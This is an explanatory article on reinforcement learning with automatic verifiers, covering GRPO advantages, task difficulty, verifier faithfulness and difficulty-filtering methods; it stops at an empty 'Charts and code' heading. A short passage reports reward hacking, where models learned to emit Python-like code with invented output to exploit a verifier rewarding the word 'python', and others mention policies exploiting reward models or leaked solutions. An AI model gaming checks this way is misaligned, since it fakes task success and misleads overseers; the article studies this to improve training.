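# How Task Difficulty and Specification Quality Affect Reinforcement Learning with Automatic Verifiers

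## What is verifier-based training, and what can be good or bad about a task?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks that a program can grade. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the passing ones more likely. Nobody has to write good answers for the model to copy or rate its answers by hand. The task may be a maths problem with an answer key, a bug in a code repository with a set of tests, or an office task in a simulated spreadsheet. Because the check determines what training reinforces, the quality of a task depends heavily on whether its check rewards the right behaviour, and also on whether the model can pass the check at all.

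### The training loop

In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of tasks, and the policy (the model being trained) makes a group of separate attempts, or rollouts, at each one. The rollouts differ because the model picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. A verifier, which can be a program, a test suite or another model acting as judge, gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than its group. It then updates the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy produces the rollouts for the next batch.

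Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, defines the advantage of rollout *i* as

advantage = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The rarer outcome always has the advantage with the larger magnitude. If six attempts had passed, each success would have had an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73.

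If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO therefore learns only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that uniform groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, filters out uniform groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation.

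To limit how much one update can change the policy, GRPO clips the ratio of each rollout's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. In the basic form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so when a solution reasons badly but reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the bad reasoning too.

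### Where the method came from

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to reduce the computation needed for training. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt will go. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of attempts at the same question. The rewards still came from a learned reward model, a network trained to score answers. With 64 attempts per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

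*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR and replaced the reward model with a verification function. It used PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts, which included maths questions with known answers and instructions with constraints that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then combined GRPO with rule-based rewards, which compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against test cases. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no supervised examples of reasoning and sampled 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

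Building these tasks has since become an industry. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and startups that build training tasks. The first tasks were in maths and coding, and demand is now growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Most quoted prices fell between $200 and $2,000 per task. The startup Mechanize estimates that training on each task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to buy.

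### The parts of a task

A coding task for an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) usually has four parts. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists them for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work whose format many training sets now share: a plain-language instruction, an environment (a self-contained copy of a computer system, with its files and tools), a test suite that serves as the verifier, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

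In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the instruction is the only specification the agent sees, but the agent may also inspect the code and data in its environment. Those files also provide information, such as a project's naming conventions or the format of its existing output. "Specification" here therefore means all the information the model has about what the task requires, including the files it can inspect.

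Most maths problems need no environment. The reference is an answer key, and the verifier extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with the key. Even this comparison can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

Task builders have a standard check for whether a task's parts fit together. *FACET* (2026), a system for generating terminal tasks, runs the verifier on the untouched environment and requires a reward of 0, then runs it after the reference solution and requires a reward of 1. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team applies a similar check to tasks made from pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit to a shared project. Their pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and each verifier must fail the code before the repair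 and pass it afterwards. The team adds that this does not guarantee a match between instruction and tests. The check covers only two cases, doing nothing and doing exactly what the original programmer did, but in training the verifier must also grade attempts that fall between them.

### One task, spoiled five ways

A very small task shows what can go wrong. The instruction is to write a Python function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it should return [2, 3].

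A strong current model will probably pass this task eight times out of eight. Nothing is wrong with the instruction or the tests, but all eight rollouts then get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the computing time. The task could become too hard if the lists were far larger than the available memory and the function had to finish within a tight time limit. The tests might still match the instruction perfectly, but if no rollout passed, the policy would again learn nothing.

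The plain task and this oversized version differ in difficulty, which is one minus the pass rate, the probability that a policy passes the task. Difficulty depends on the policy as well as the task, so it can change during training. The plain version may be hard for a small model at the start and trivial for the same model later. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a starting pass rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

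If the word "sorted" were deleted from the original task's instruction but the tests still compared the output with a sorted list, a function that returned [3, 2] would follow the instruction and earn 0. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real case of a missing requirement in a widely used benchmark of software repairs. The original programmer had fixed three faults in a function from a mathematics library, but the task description mentions only one of them, while the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the description and failed the tests.

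Tests can also accept wrong code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses this same list function as its example. ChatGPT wrote a version that sorts the common elements and then converts them into a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. This version passed the benchmark's own tests because small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out of a Python set in ascending order. Passing [6, 8, 1] as both lists exposes the mistake. A wrong response that earns a reward is called a false positive.

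The last way to spoil the task is for the verifier to reject a correct response, which is called a false negative. Suppose the tests import a helper function called `merge_unique`, which isn't mentioned in the instruction or needed for the job. Correct solutions that don't define a function with that name crash and earn 0. OpenAI found this problem in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, and the description gives no hint of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a smaller mismatch, in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

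Faithfulness is the degree to which passing the verifier coincides with meeting the specification. The weak tests, the deleted word and the surplus helper all reduce it. The deleted word and the helper look alike in training because both produce false negatives, but they need different fixes. The instruction should change in the first case, because the author did want a sorted list, and the test should change in the second, because nobody needed the helper.

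The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* uses the word a little differently, measuring faithfulness against the user's intent. It treats as separate questions whether the instruction expresses that intent and whether the tests match the instruction. By that definition, tests for sorted output are faithful to the intent, and only the instruction is at fault. Measuring against the specification instead emphasizes the information available to the model, which doesn't include unwritten intentions.

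Such faults are not rare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and uses categories close to the versions above: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. These are evaluation tasks, so the figures do not apply directly to training sets, but people often build coding tasks for training from the same kind of material.

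Faithfulness and difficulty are distinct, but a pass rate can't separate them. A policy may fail all eight attempts because the function is too hard for it to write or because the tests require a name that the task description doesn't give.

A third property is cleanliness, which means having no wrong answer keys, broken environments, duplicates or leaked solutions. A wrong key also harms faithfulness, because the verifier then rewards the wrong answer. A leaked solution does not always harm faithfulness. For example, if the builder leaves the reference solution in a folder that the agent can read, every program that passes may be correct even though the policy is practising copying.

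An attempt can pass every test and still be a poor training example, and *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. An AI agent built about 15,000 terminal tasks, and a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, attempted them. Of 14,040 attempts, 5,004 passed every test. The same model then judged these 5,004 and kept only 3,221, removing attempts that were too short to teach much or in which code comments or leaked solutions had made the task easier. This review was meant to select examples for a model to imitate, so it may be stricter than reinforcement learning needs.

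Finally, strictness is how much a solution must satisfy before the verifier rewards it. Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1 in HumanEval, the benchmark that contains the list function, and measured success across 26 models fell by as much as 28.9%. The added tests made the verifier both stricter and more faithful, partly because the researchers screened out inputs that the function was never meant to handle. The import of `merge_unique` also makes the verifier stricter, but less faithful. Neither change can make the task easier, because adding a required test cannot raise a fixed policy's pass rate.

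### Four ways of keeping score

Researchers judge the outcome of training by several scores, which differ in the tasks they cover and in what counts as success.

| Score | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Training tasks | A pass from the training verifier, mistakes included |
| Oracle reward | Training tasks | A pass from a fully correct verifier |
| Held-out performance | Tasks not used in training | A pass from the verifier of those tasks |
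| pass@k | Either set | At least one pass in k attempts |

Training reward and oracle reward differ when the verifier makes mistakes. A fully correct verifier is usually impractical or impossible to build, so Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used decimal arithmetic, where exact checking is easy, and added faults on purpose. One faulty verifier rewarded any response that contained the word "python". The models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, gradually shifted to writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to good solutions, and the oracle reward fell almost to zero. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a fault in the task or verifier instead of doing the task.

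Even a perfect verifier does not guarantee better held-out performance, because the policy may improve only on the kind of problem it was trained on. Lambert and colleagues found that scores rose on test sets that matched their training data, but the average over all their evaluations did not necessarily rise. Their final 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while its overall average went from 64.4 to 64.8. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other evaluations.

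Held-out scores can also overstate a model's ability when the model has already seen the tasks. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The last score, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. Generate n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

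pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. For the group of eight with two successes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, about 0.79. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by polarisation, in which training pushes some problems towards certain success and makes others less likely to be solved. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training raises the pass rate on one from 0.5 to 0.95 but lowers it on the other from 0.05 to 0. Pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.475. Pass@64 falls from about 0.98 to 0.5, because 64 tries almost always solved the harder problem before training and never do afterwards.

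Researchers still dispute how often real training does this and what it means. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes the two main positions. One research group found that the original model overtakes the trained one at large k, and concluded that training reweights abilities the model already had. Another argues that longer training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has some evidence for both. Some problems that the starting policy had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset this gain as training continued.

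## Why does a model learn most from tasks it solves only some of the time?

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures, and the policy's pass rate determines how often these occur. In groups of eight, a policy that passes half the time produces a mixed group almost every time, while one that passes once in a hundred attempts usually produces eight failures.

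### From pass rate to learning signal

Let p be the pass rate and G the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The variance of the reward, which measures how much the reward differs between rollouts, is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always passes or always fails.

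| Pass rate | Reward variance | Share of groups of 8 that are mixed | Share of groups of 64 that are mixed | Rollouts needed per mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0475 | 34% | 96% | 24 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 8% | 47% | 104 |

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the policy. Take the earlier example of eight rollouts with two successes, where each success had an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. GRPO averages over the eight rollouts, so the successes together carry a weight of 2 × 1.73 ÷ 8 = 0.433, and the failures carry −0.433. That number is also the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this always holds for pass/fail rewards. If k of the G rollouts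 pass, then

update = [√(k(G − k)) ÷ G] × (average direction of successes − average direction of failures)

where a rollout's "direction" is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make that rollout more probable. The multiplier in front is 0.5 when four of eight pass, 0.33 when one passes and 0 when none do. It isn't the whole size of the update, because the difference between the two directions also varies from task to task. The identity also leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

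Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for rare successes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantage of a success as √((G − k)/k), where k of the G attempts in a group succeed. A lone success among eight attempts therefore has an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, these would be 0.875 and 0.5. The division thus raises the lone success's advantage from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a success in the evenly split group.

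In very large groups, the multiplier approaches √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. As a result, GRPO gives a small gain in pass rate on a 5% task about 2.3 times the weight of the same gain on a 50% task, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally. GRPO also gives very easy tasks the same extra weight as very hard ones. Bay and Yearick compared the two methods in a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each with a one-number policy instead of a language model. In the same number of steps, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of the tasks to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88.

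### Rare successes may still get too little weight

With eight rollouts, a mixed group contains at least one success, so its average reward is at least 0.125. If the true pass rate is 0.01, the average reward in every mixed group is at least twelve times too high. Measured against the true pass rate, the advantage before the division should be 0.99 for a success and −0.01 for a failure. Instead, a success gets at most 0.875 and a failure gets −0.125 or lower. On very easy tasks the errors reverse, and failures get too small a penalty.

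Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this happens on average for any pass rate other than 0.5. The bias exists only among mixed groups, and the error averages to zero when uniform groups are included. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For the 1% task, a success would have a normalised advantage of 9.95 if measured against the true pass rate, but in a group of eight it can get at most 2.65.

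Their correction keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy. When the policy's accuracy on a task appears to be below this estimate, the correction gives successes more weight and failures less, and it does the opposite on easier tasks. Added to GRPO, it raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH500, the 4B model's gain came almost entirely from the hardest problems.

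Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a related criticism of DAPO's practice of discarding uniform groups. They calculate that, with eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.1, this practice multiplies the average penalty for a failure by 1.92 but barely changes the average reward for a success. The calculation is right, but the filter doesn't change any advantage within a mixed group, and each group's advantages still sum to zero. The average penalty grows because the average no longer includes the zeros from all-fail groups.

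Their remedy does change the balance, by doubling the advantage of successes whenever fewer than half the group passes. With 16 rollouts per task, it beat GRPO, DAPO and another variant by about 5 points on average over seven maths benchmarks, for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Together with Yang and colleagues' results, this is fair evidence that extra weight on rare successes helps models of this size on maths. It is weaker evidence for either explanation of why, because neither correction uses the weights its theory implies.

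### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Many tasks in ordinary training sets produce no mixed groups. *SPEED-RL* (2025) took 1,000 problems from the DAPO training set and sampled 50 answers to each. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved about 34% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B never solved 25.8%. Bay and Yearick used published pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the 215,608 maths problems in Big-Math and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. Even with groups of 64, the figure would be 17%.

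The simplest remedy is to estimate pass rates before training and drop the extremes. This is cheap, but the estimates go out of date as the policy improves. Dynamic sampling, the method in *DAPO* (2025), filters during training instead:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and sample a group of rollouts for each.
2. Discard every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail.
3. Draw more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups.
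4. Update the policy on that batch.

DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 rollouts per task and added its changes to GRPO one at a time. The last change, the dynamic sampling filter, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any single change, though it shows only what the filter adds on top of the others. The filter needs extra rollouts, but training reached the same score sooner with it. In DAPO's system, each training step already had to wait for the longest responses, so the extra sampling did not necessarily slow it down.

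A smaller comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found the opposite. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it, while using more compute. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a task and leave only bad ones. DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so that explanation doesn't fit and the cause remains unclear, though the result may still be sound.

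Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested narrower filters. They gave Qwen2.5-3B some supervised training on worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per task. These are the averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Which tasks the trainer used | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 26.3 |
| Pass rate 0.2–0.8, estimated beforehand with the starting model | 26.3 |
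| Pass rate 0.2–0.8, estimated beforehand with a 7B model | 28.4 |
| Mixed groups only, filtered during training | 27.3 |
| Pass rate 0.2–0.8, filtered during training | 29.8 |
| Pass rate 0.3–0.7, filtered during training | 30.1 |
| Pass rate 0.4–0.6, filtered during training | 29.9 |

Curricula that sorted the preselected tasks by difficulty scored 26.7 and 27.8. Filters that removed only the easiest or only the hardest tasks scored 23.8 to 25.9, worse than no filter. With Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.3–0.7 band scored 41.8, compared with 39.6 without a filter.

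The small differences in these results mean little. One extra correct answer on AIME raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points, so the three narrow bands are effectively tied. Removing only all-fail groups gave a score of 24.9, below unfiltered training, even though GRPO learns nothing about correctness from those groups. Chance probably explains part of that gap. The evidence for faster training is stronger. With a 0.4–0.6 band, training passed the best validation score of unfiltered GRPO in less than half the updates. That band also needed many more rollouts to fill each batch, so the saving was smaller when Bae and colleagues measured time instead of updates.

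Hard cut-offs may also cause the policy to forget skills it is no longer trained on. *DARE* (2026) therefore samples tasks with a probability that peaks at an estimated pass rate of 0.5 and declines smoothly towards both ends. Easy and hard tasks stay in training but appear less often.

Filtering also doesn't make hard tasks productive. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's fixed group size will usually discard hard tasks and so concentrate training on a narrow middle band of difficulty. It gives harder tasks more rollouts instead. Bay and Yearick calculate that, to get 95% of the multiplier that an unlimited group would give, a trainer needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05. A task with a 1% pass rate still yields about one success per hundred rollouts, however large the groups are.

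### Environments that adjust their own difficulty

Filtering can only select from existing tasks, and it usually requires running rollouts on a task to find out that it is unsuitable. A program that generates tasks can avoid both problems by making new tasks at the right difficulty. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 such programs by hand. Each program, called an environment, has a text template, a generator that fills it in at a chosen difficulty level, and a verifier. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. The model has to work out the answer without running code, while the verifier can run a sorting program. Some environments don't need a program that solves the problem. A Sudoku verifier, for instance, only checks the finished grid against the rules.

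RLVE adjusts each environment separately:

1. Training starts with only level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new problem, the generator picks a level at random from the current range.
3. The trainer records the policy's accuracy on problems from the highest level in the range.
4. After enough attempts at that level, if accuracy is at least 90%, the trainer adds the next level. Either way, it then resets the count.
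5. Once the range reaches a maximum width, adding a level at the top removes one from the bottom.

This procedure gives the policy problems just beyond what it has mastered, and dynamic sampling then removes any remaining groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. The policy must nearly master a level before the next one appears, so the procedure does not aim for a pass rate of 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. When the fixed range covered only levels 0 and 1, the policy mastered every problem, the share of mixed groups fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range went up to level 100, learning continued, but far fewer groups were mixed than under RLVE. RLVE matched or beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 on test problems from the same environment, even though the fixed range had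 an unfair advantage because those problems came from almost exactly that range. RLVE also did better than the fixed ranges on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

No single fixed difficulty range suits many environments. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the highest difficulty level in use varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of those levels but still gave worse held-out results, both for the 7B model and for three 1.5B models.

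The most widely quoted RLVE result comes from training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had already stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing on the original problems for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49. RLVE added new kinds of task as well as adaptive difficulty, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The comparisons with fixed difficulty ranges are better evidence for adaptive difficulty.

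Zeng and colleagues found that language models could not yet build good environments without human help. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work in *SCALER* by starting from programming-contest problems, which already have known solutions and stated limits on input size. A language model, GLM-4.6, writes a generator that makes random inputs of a requested size. The pipeline then runs several independent solutions on those inputs and requires their outputs to agree. It also generates multiple inputs of the same size and requires the answers to vary, so that the policy can't succeed by memorising a common answer. This produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems.

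SCALER raises or lowers the difficulty of an environment after every training step:

new difficulty = old difficulty + step size × (accuracy − target accuracy)

The resulting difficulty must stay between 0 and the environment's maximum. A difficulty of 2.3 means that three in ten problems come from level 3 and seven in ten from level 2. Unlike RLVE, SCALER can lower the difficulty again if the policy gets worse.

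It also changes which 64 environments are in use. It replaces an environment with a new one from the pool if the environment's difficulty has not trended upward over the last ten steps, if the policy has failed everything in it for five steps, or if it has stayed at its maximum level for five steps. Replaced environments return to the pool because a stronger policy may be able to learn from them later.

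Xu and colleagues compared SCALER with GRPO training on two fixed maths datasets, MATH and DeepMath-103K. They averaged scores across three maths benchmarks, one test of broad knowledge and one of general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | MATH | DeepMath-103K | SCALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.74 | 38.89 | 39.07 | 40.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.91 | 52.04 | 51.08 | 54.25 |

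SCALER did not give the best score on every benchmark. The 1.7B model scored 12.91 on AIME 2024 after training with SCALER and 15.20 after training on MATH. The 4B model scored 84.4 on MATH-500 with SCALER and 86.6 after training on DeepMath-103K. SCALER's advantage was more consistent outside maths. Setting difficulty levels at random instead of by SCALER's rule lowered the 4B model's average score, as did turning off environment replacement.

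Both projects also show that harder versions of one task can't replace different tasks. A longer list to sort is a new problem, but it uses the same template and allows the same kinds of mistake. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with the same setup, and held-out accuracy rose with the number of environments for all four. Even the single environment could generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. In SCALER, a policy trained on only eight environments kept advancing to harder levels, but it scored lower on the benchmarks than policies trained on more environments.

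### Hints and partial solutions

If the policy never passes a task, a trainer can make the task easier by revealing part of the reference solution. Suppose a problem has two stages. The policy completes the first stage 2% of the time, and when it does, it completes the second stage half the time. Its pass rate is therefore 1%, and only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. If the instruction includes the result of the first stage, the pass rate rises to 50% and 99% of groups contain both.

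With the hint, however, the policy practises only the second stage. Even if it learns to complete that stage every time, its pass rate without the hint will be 2% unless training also improves the first stage. The trainer therefore has to shorten or withdraw the hint as the policy improves. Held-out tests should also omit hints, because the pass rate with a hint can rise a lot while the pass rate without one barely changes.

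The same idea can be reversed for tasks that have become too easy. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has the model continue from the opening of a failed attempt. The model then fails more often, so groups of attempts again contain both successes and failures, and it practices recovering from a bad start.

### Limits of the argument

The formula for mixed groups describes how often a task produces a signal, not how useful that signal is. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested whether this distinction matters by removing tasks from a training set of 1,023. Removing 218 tasks in one version reduced the expected number of mixed groups by about 5%, and removing 404 in another reduced it by about 28%. Over five runs of each version, held-out accuracy differed between the two by 0.25 points on one test and 0.01 on the other, perhaps because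 training on the remaining tasks developed much the same skills.

There is also a theoretical argument for a pass rate of 0.5, but it holds only when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is strong. Bae and colleagues consider the policy that would best balance reward against this drift. They give p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on its distance from the starting model, where p is the pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty. This expression is greatest at p = 0.5, but it is an approximation for large β, not a true lower bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1 it gives 0.125, slightly above the exact distance of 0.120. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 0.1. Hard tasks then leave the most room for improvement, even though they produce fewer mixed groups.

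The argument also assumes that every rollout uses the same amount of compute. An agent that is failing a task may keep working until it runs out of time, while a successful one stops early. If rollouts on a hard task take three times as long, the 14 rollouts per mixed group that the table lists for a pass rate of 0.1 use as much compute as 42 ordinary ones.

Finally, a pass rate of 0.5 is ideal only if the verifier grades correctly. Gupta and Joshi explain that random grading errors multiply the average learning signal by one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, at least when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, 70% of the signal remains. Errors also distort the choice of tasks. If a policy can't solve a task but the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong answers, the task appears to have a pass rate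 of 0.1, and 57% of its groups of eight contain both passes and failures. A task that the policy always solves appears to have the ideal pass rate of 0.5 if the verifier rejects half of the answers. A filter based on pass rates would keep both tasks, although the policy can't learn anything correct from either.

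## Do harder training tasks produce better models?

Harder tasks tend to help when the model can already solve them some of the time. Tasks it almost never solves usually add little, and in several experiments with small models they made results worse. The published findings seem to contradict each other largely because researchers use "hard" for very different pass rates.

### Training on the hardest tenth

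In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tasks a developer should choose if the budget covers only a tenth of those available. To estimate difficulty before training, they sampled five answers from the model for each problem in GSM8K and ten for each problem in an object-tracking task, where the model reads a series of swaps and says where the objects end up. They then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the easiest 10%, the hardest 10%, 10% near the middle and a random 10%, with the same number of updates and rollouts for each. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

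| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Object tracking | Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

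Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best results in all six comparisons. Pikus and colleagues explain this by the "learnable percentage", the share of training updates with a mixed group. For Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, it was 29.5% with the hardest problems and 7.8% with the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. Across all the runs in the table, the learnable percentage accounts for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy gains (R² = 0.66). The relationship also holds within each combination of model and task, where R² is about 0.72.

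Mixed groups don't fully explain the gains. With Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, the middle and random subsets had almost the same learnable percentage (18.9% and 18.4%), but training on the random subset produced a gain 10.5 points larger. This may be because a random sample contains a wider range of problems.

A second experiment split the problems at a pass rate of 25%. On GSM8K, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 14 to 16 points higher after training on problems below that rate than after training on the same number of problems above it. Training on only the harder problems also matched or beat training on both groups together.

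The paper's broader claims need some correction:

- The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the paper's results is 40.3 points.
- The paper also claims better results on much harder problems, because only training on the hardest subset raised Qwen3-4B's pass@8 on AIME 2025, from 33.3% to 40%. That test had 15 questions, so the gain is one question.
- The object-tracking results come from about 12 training problems per subset and 125 test problems, so each test problem is worth 0.8 points.

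The starting scores also look low. A model that gains 39.4 points must have started at 60.6% or below, which is poor for a 14-billion-parameter model on school maths. Pikus and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 40.3 points and so started below 60%. A different model that Lambert and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on GSM8K before RLVR. Some problems may therefore have counted as hard because the model gave its answer in the wrong form or ran out of space. Training on them would then teach the model to present its answers properly, which the easiest problems could not do because the model already got them right.

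The Llama results are also much closer together. Training on the easiest subset produced a gain of 36.5 points, compared with 39.4 for the middle subset, 40.3 for the hardest and 39.4 for the random one. The learnable percentage rose from 20.9% on the easiest subset to 55.2% on the hardest, but the gain rose by less than four points. Extra learning signal seems to add little once a weaker model gets a signal from a fifth of its updates.

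Most importantly, the hardest tenth of GSM8K is hard only relative to the rest of an easy dataset. The three models in the table got mixed groups in 30% to 40% of their updates on these problems, so they were solving many of them. The experiment supports choosing difficult but solvable tasks over nearly mastered ones, but it can't show what happens with tasks the model never solves.

### Charts and code

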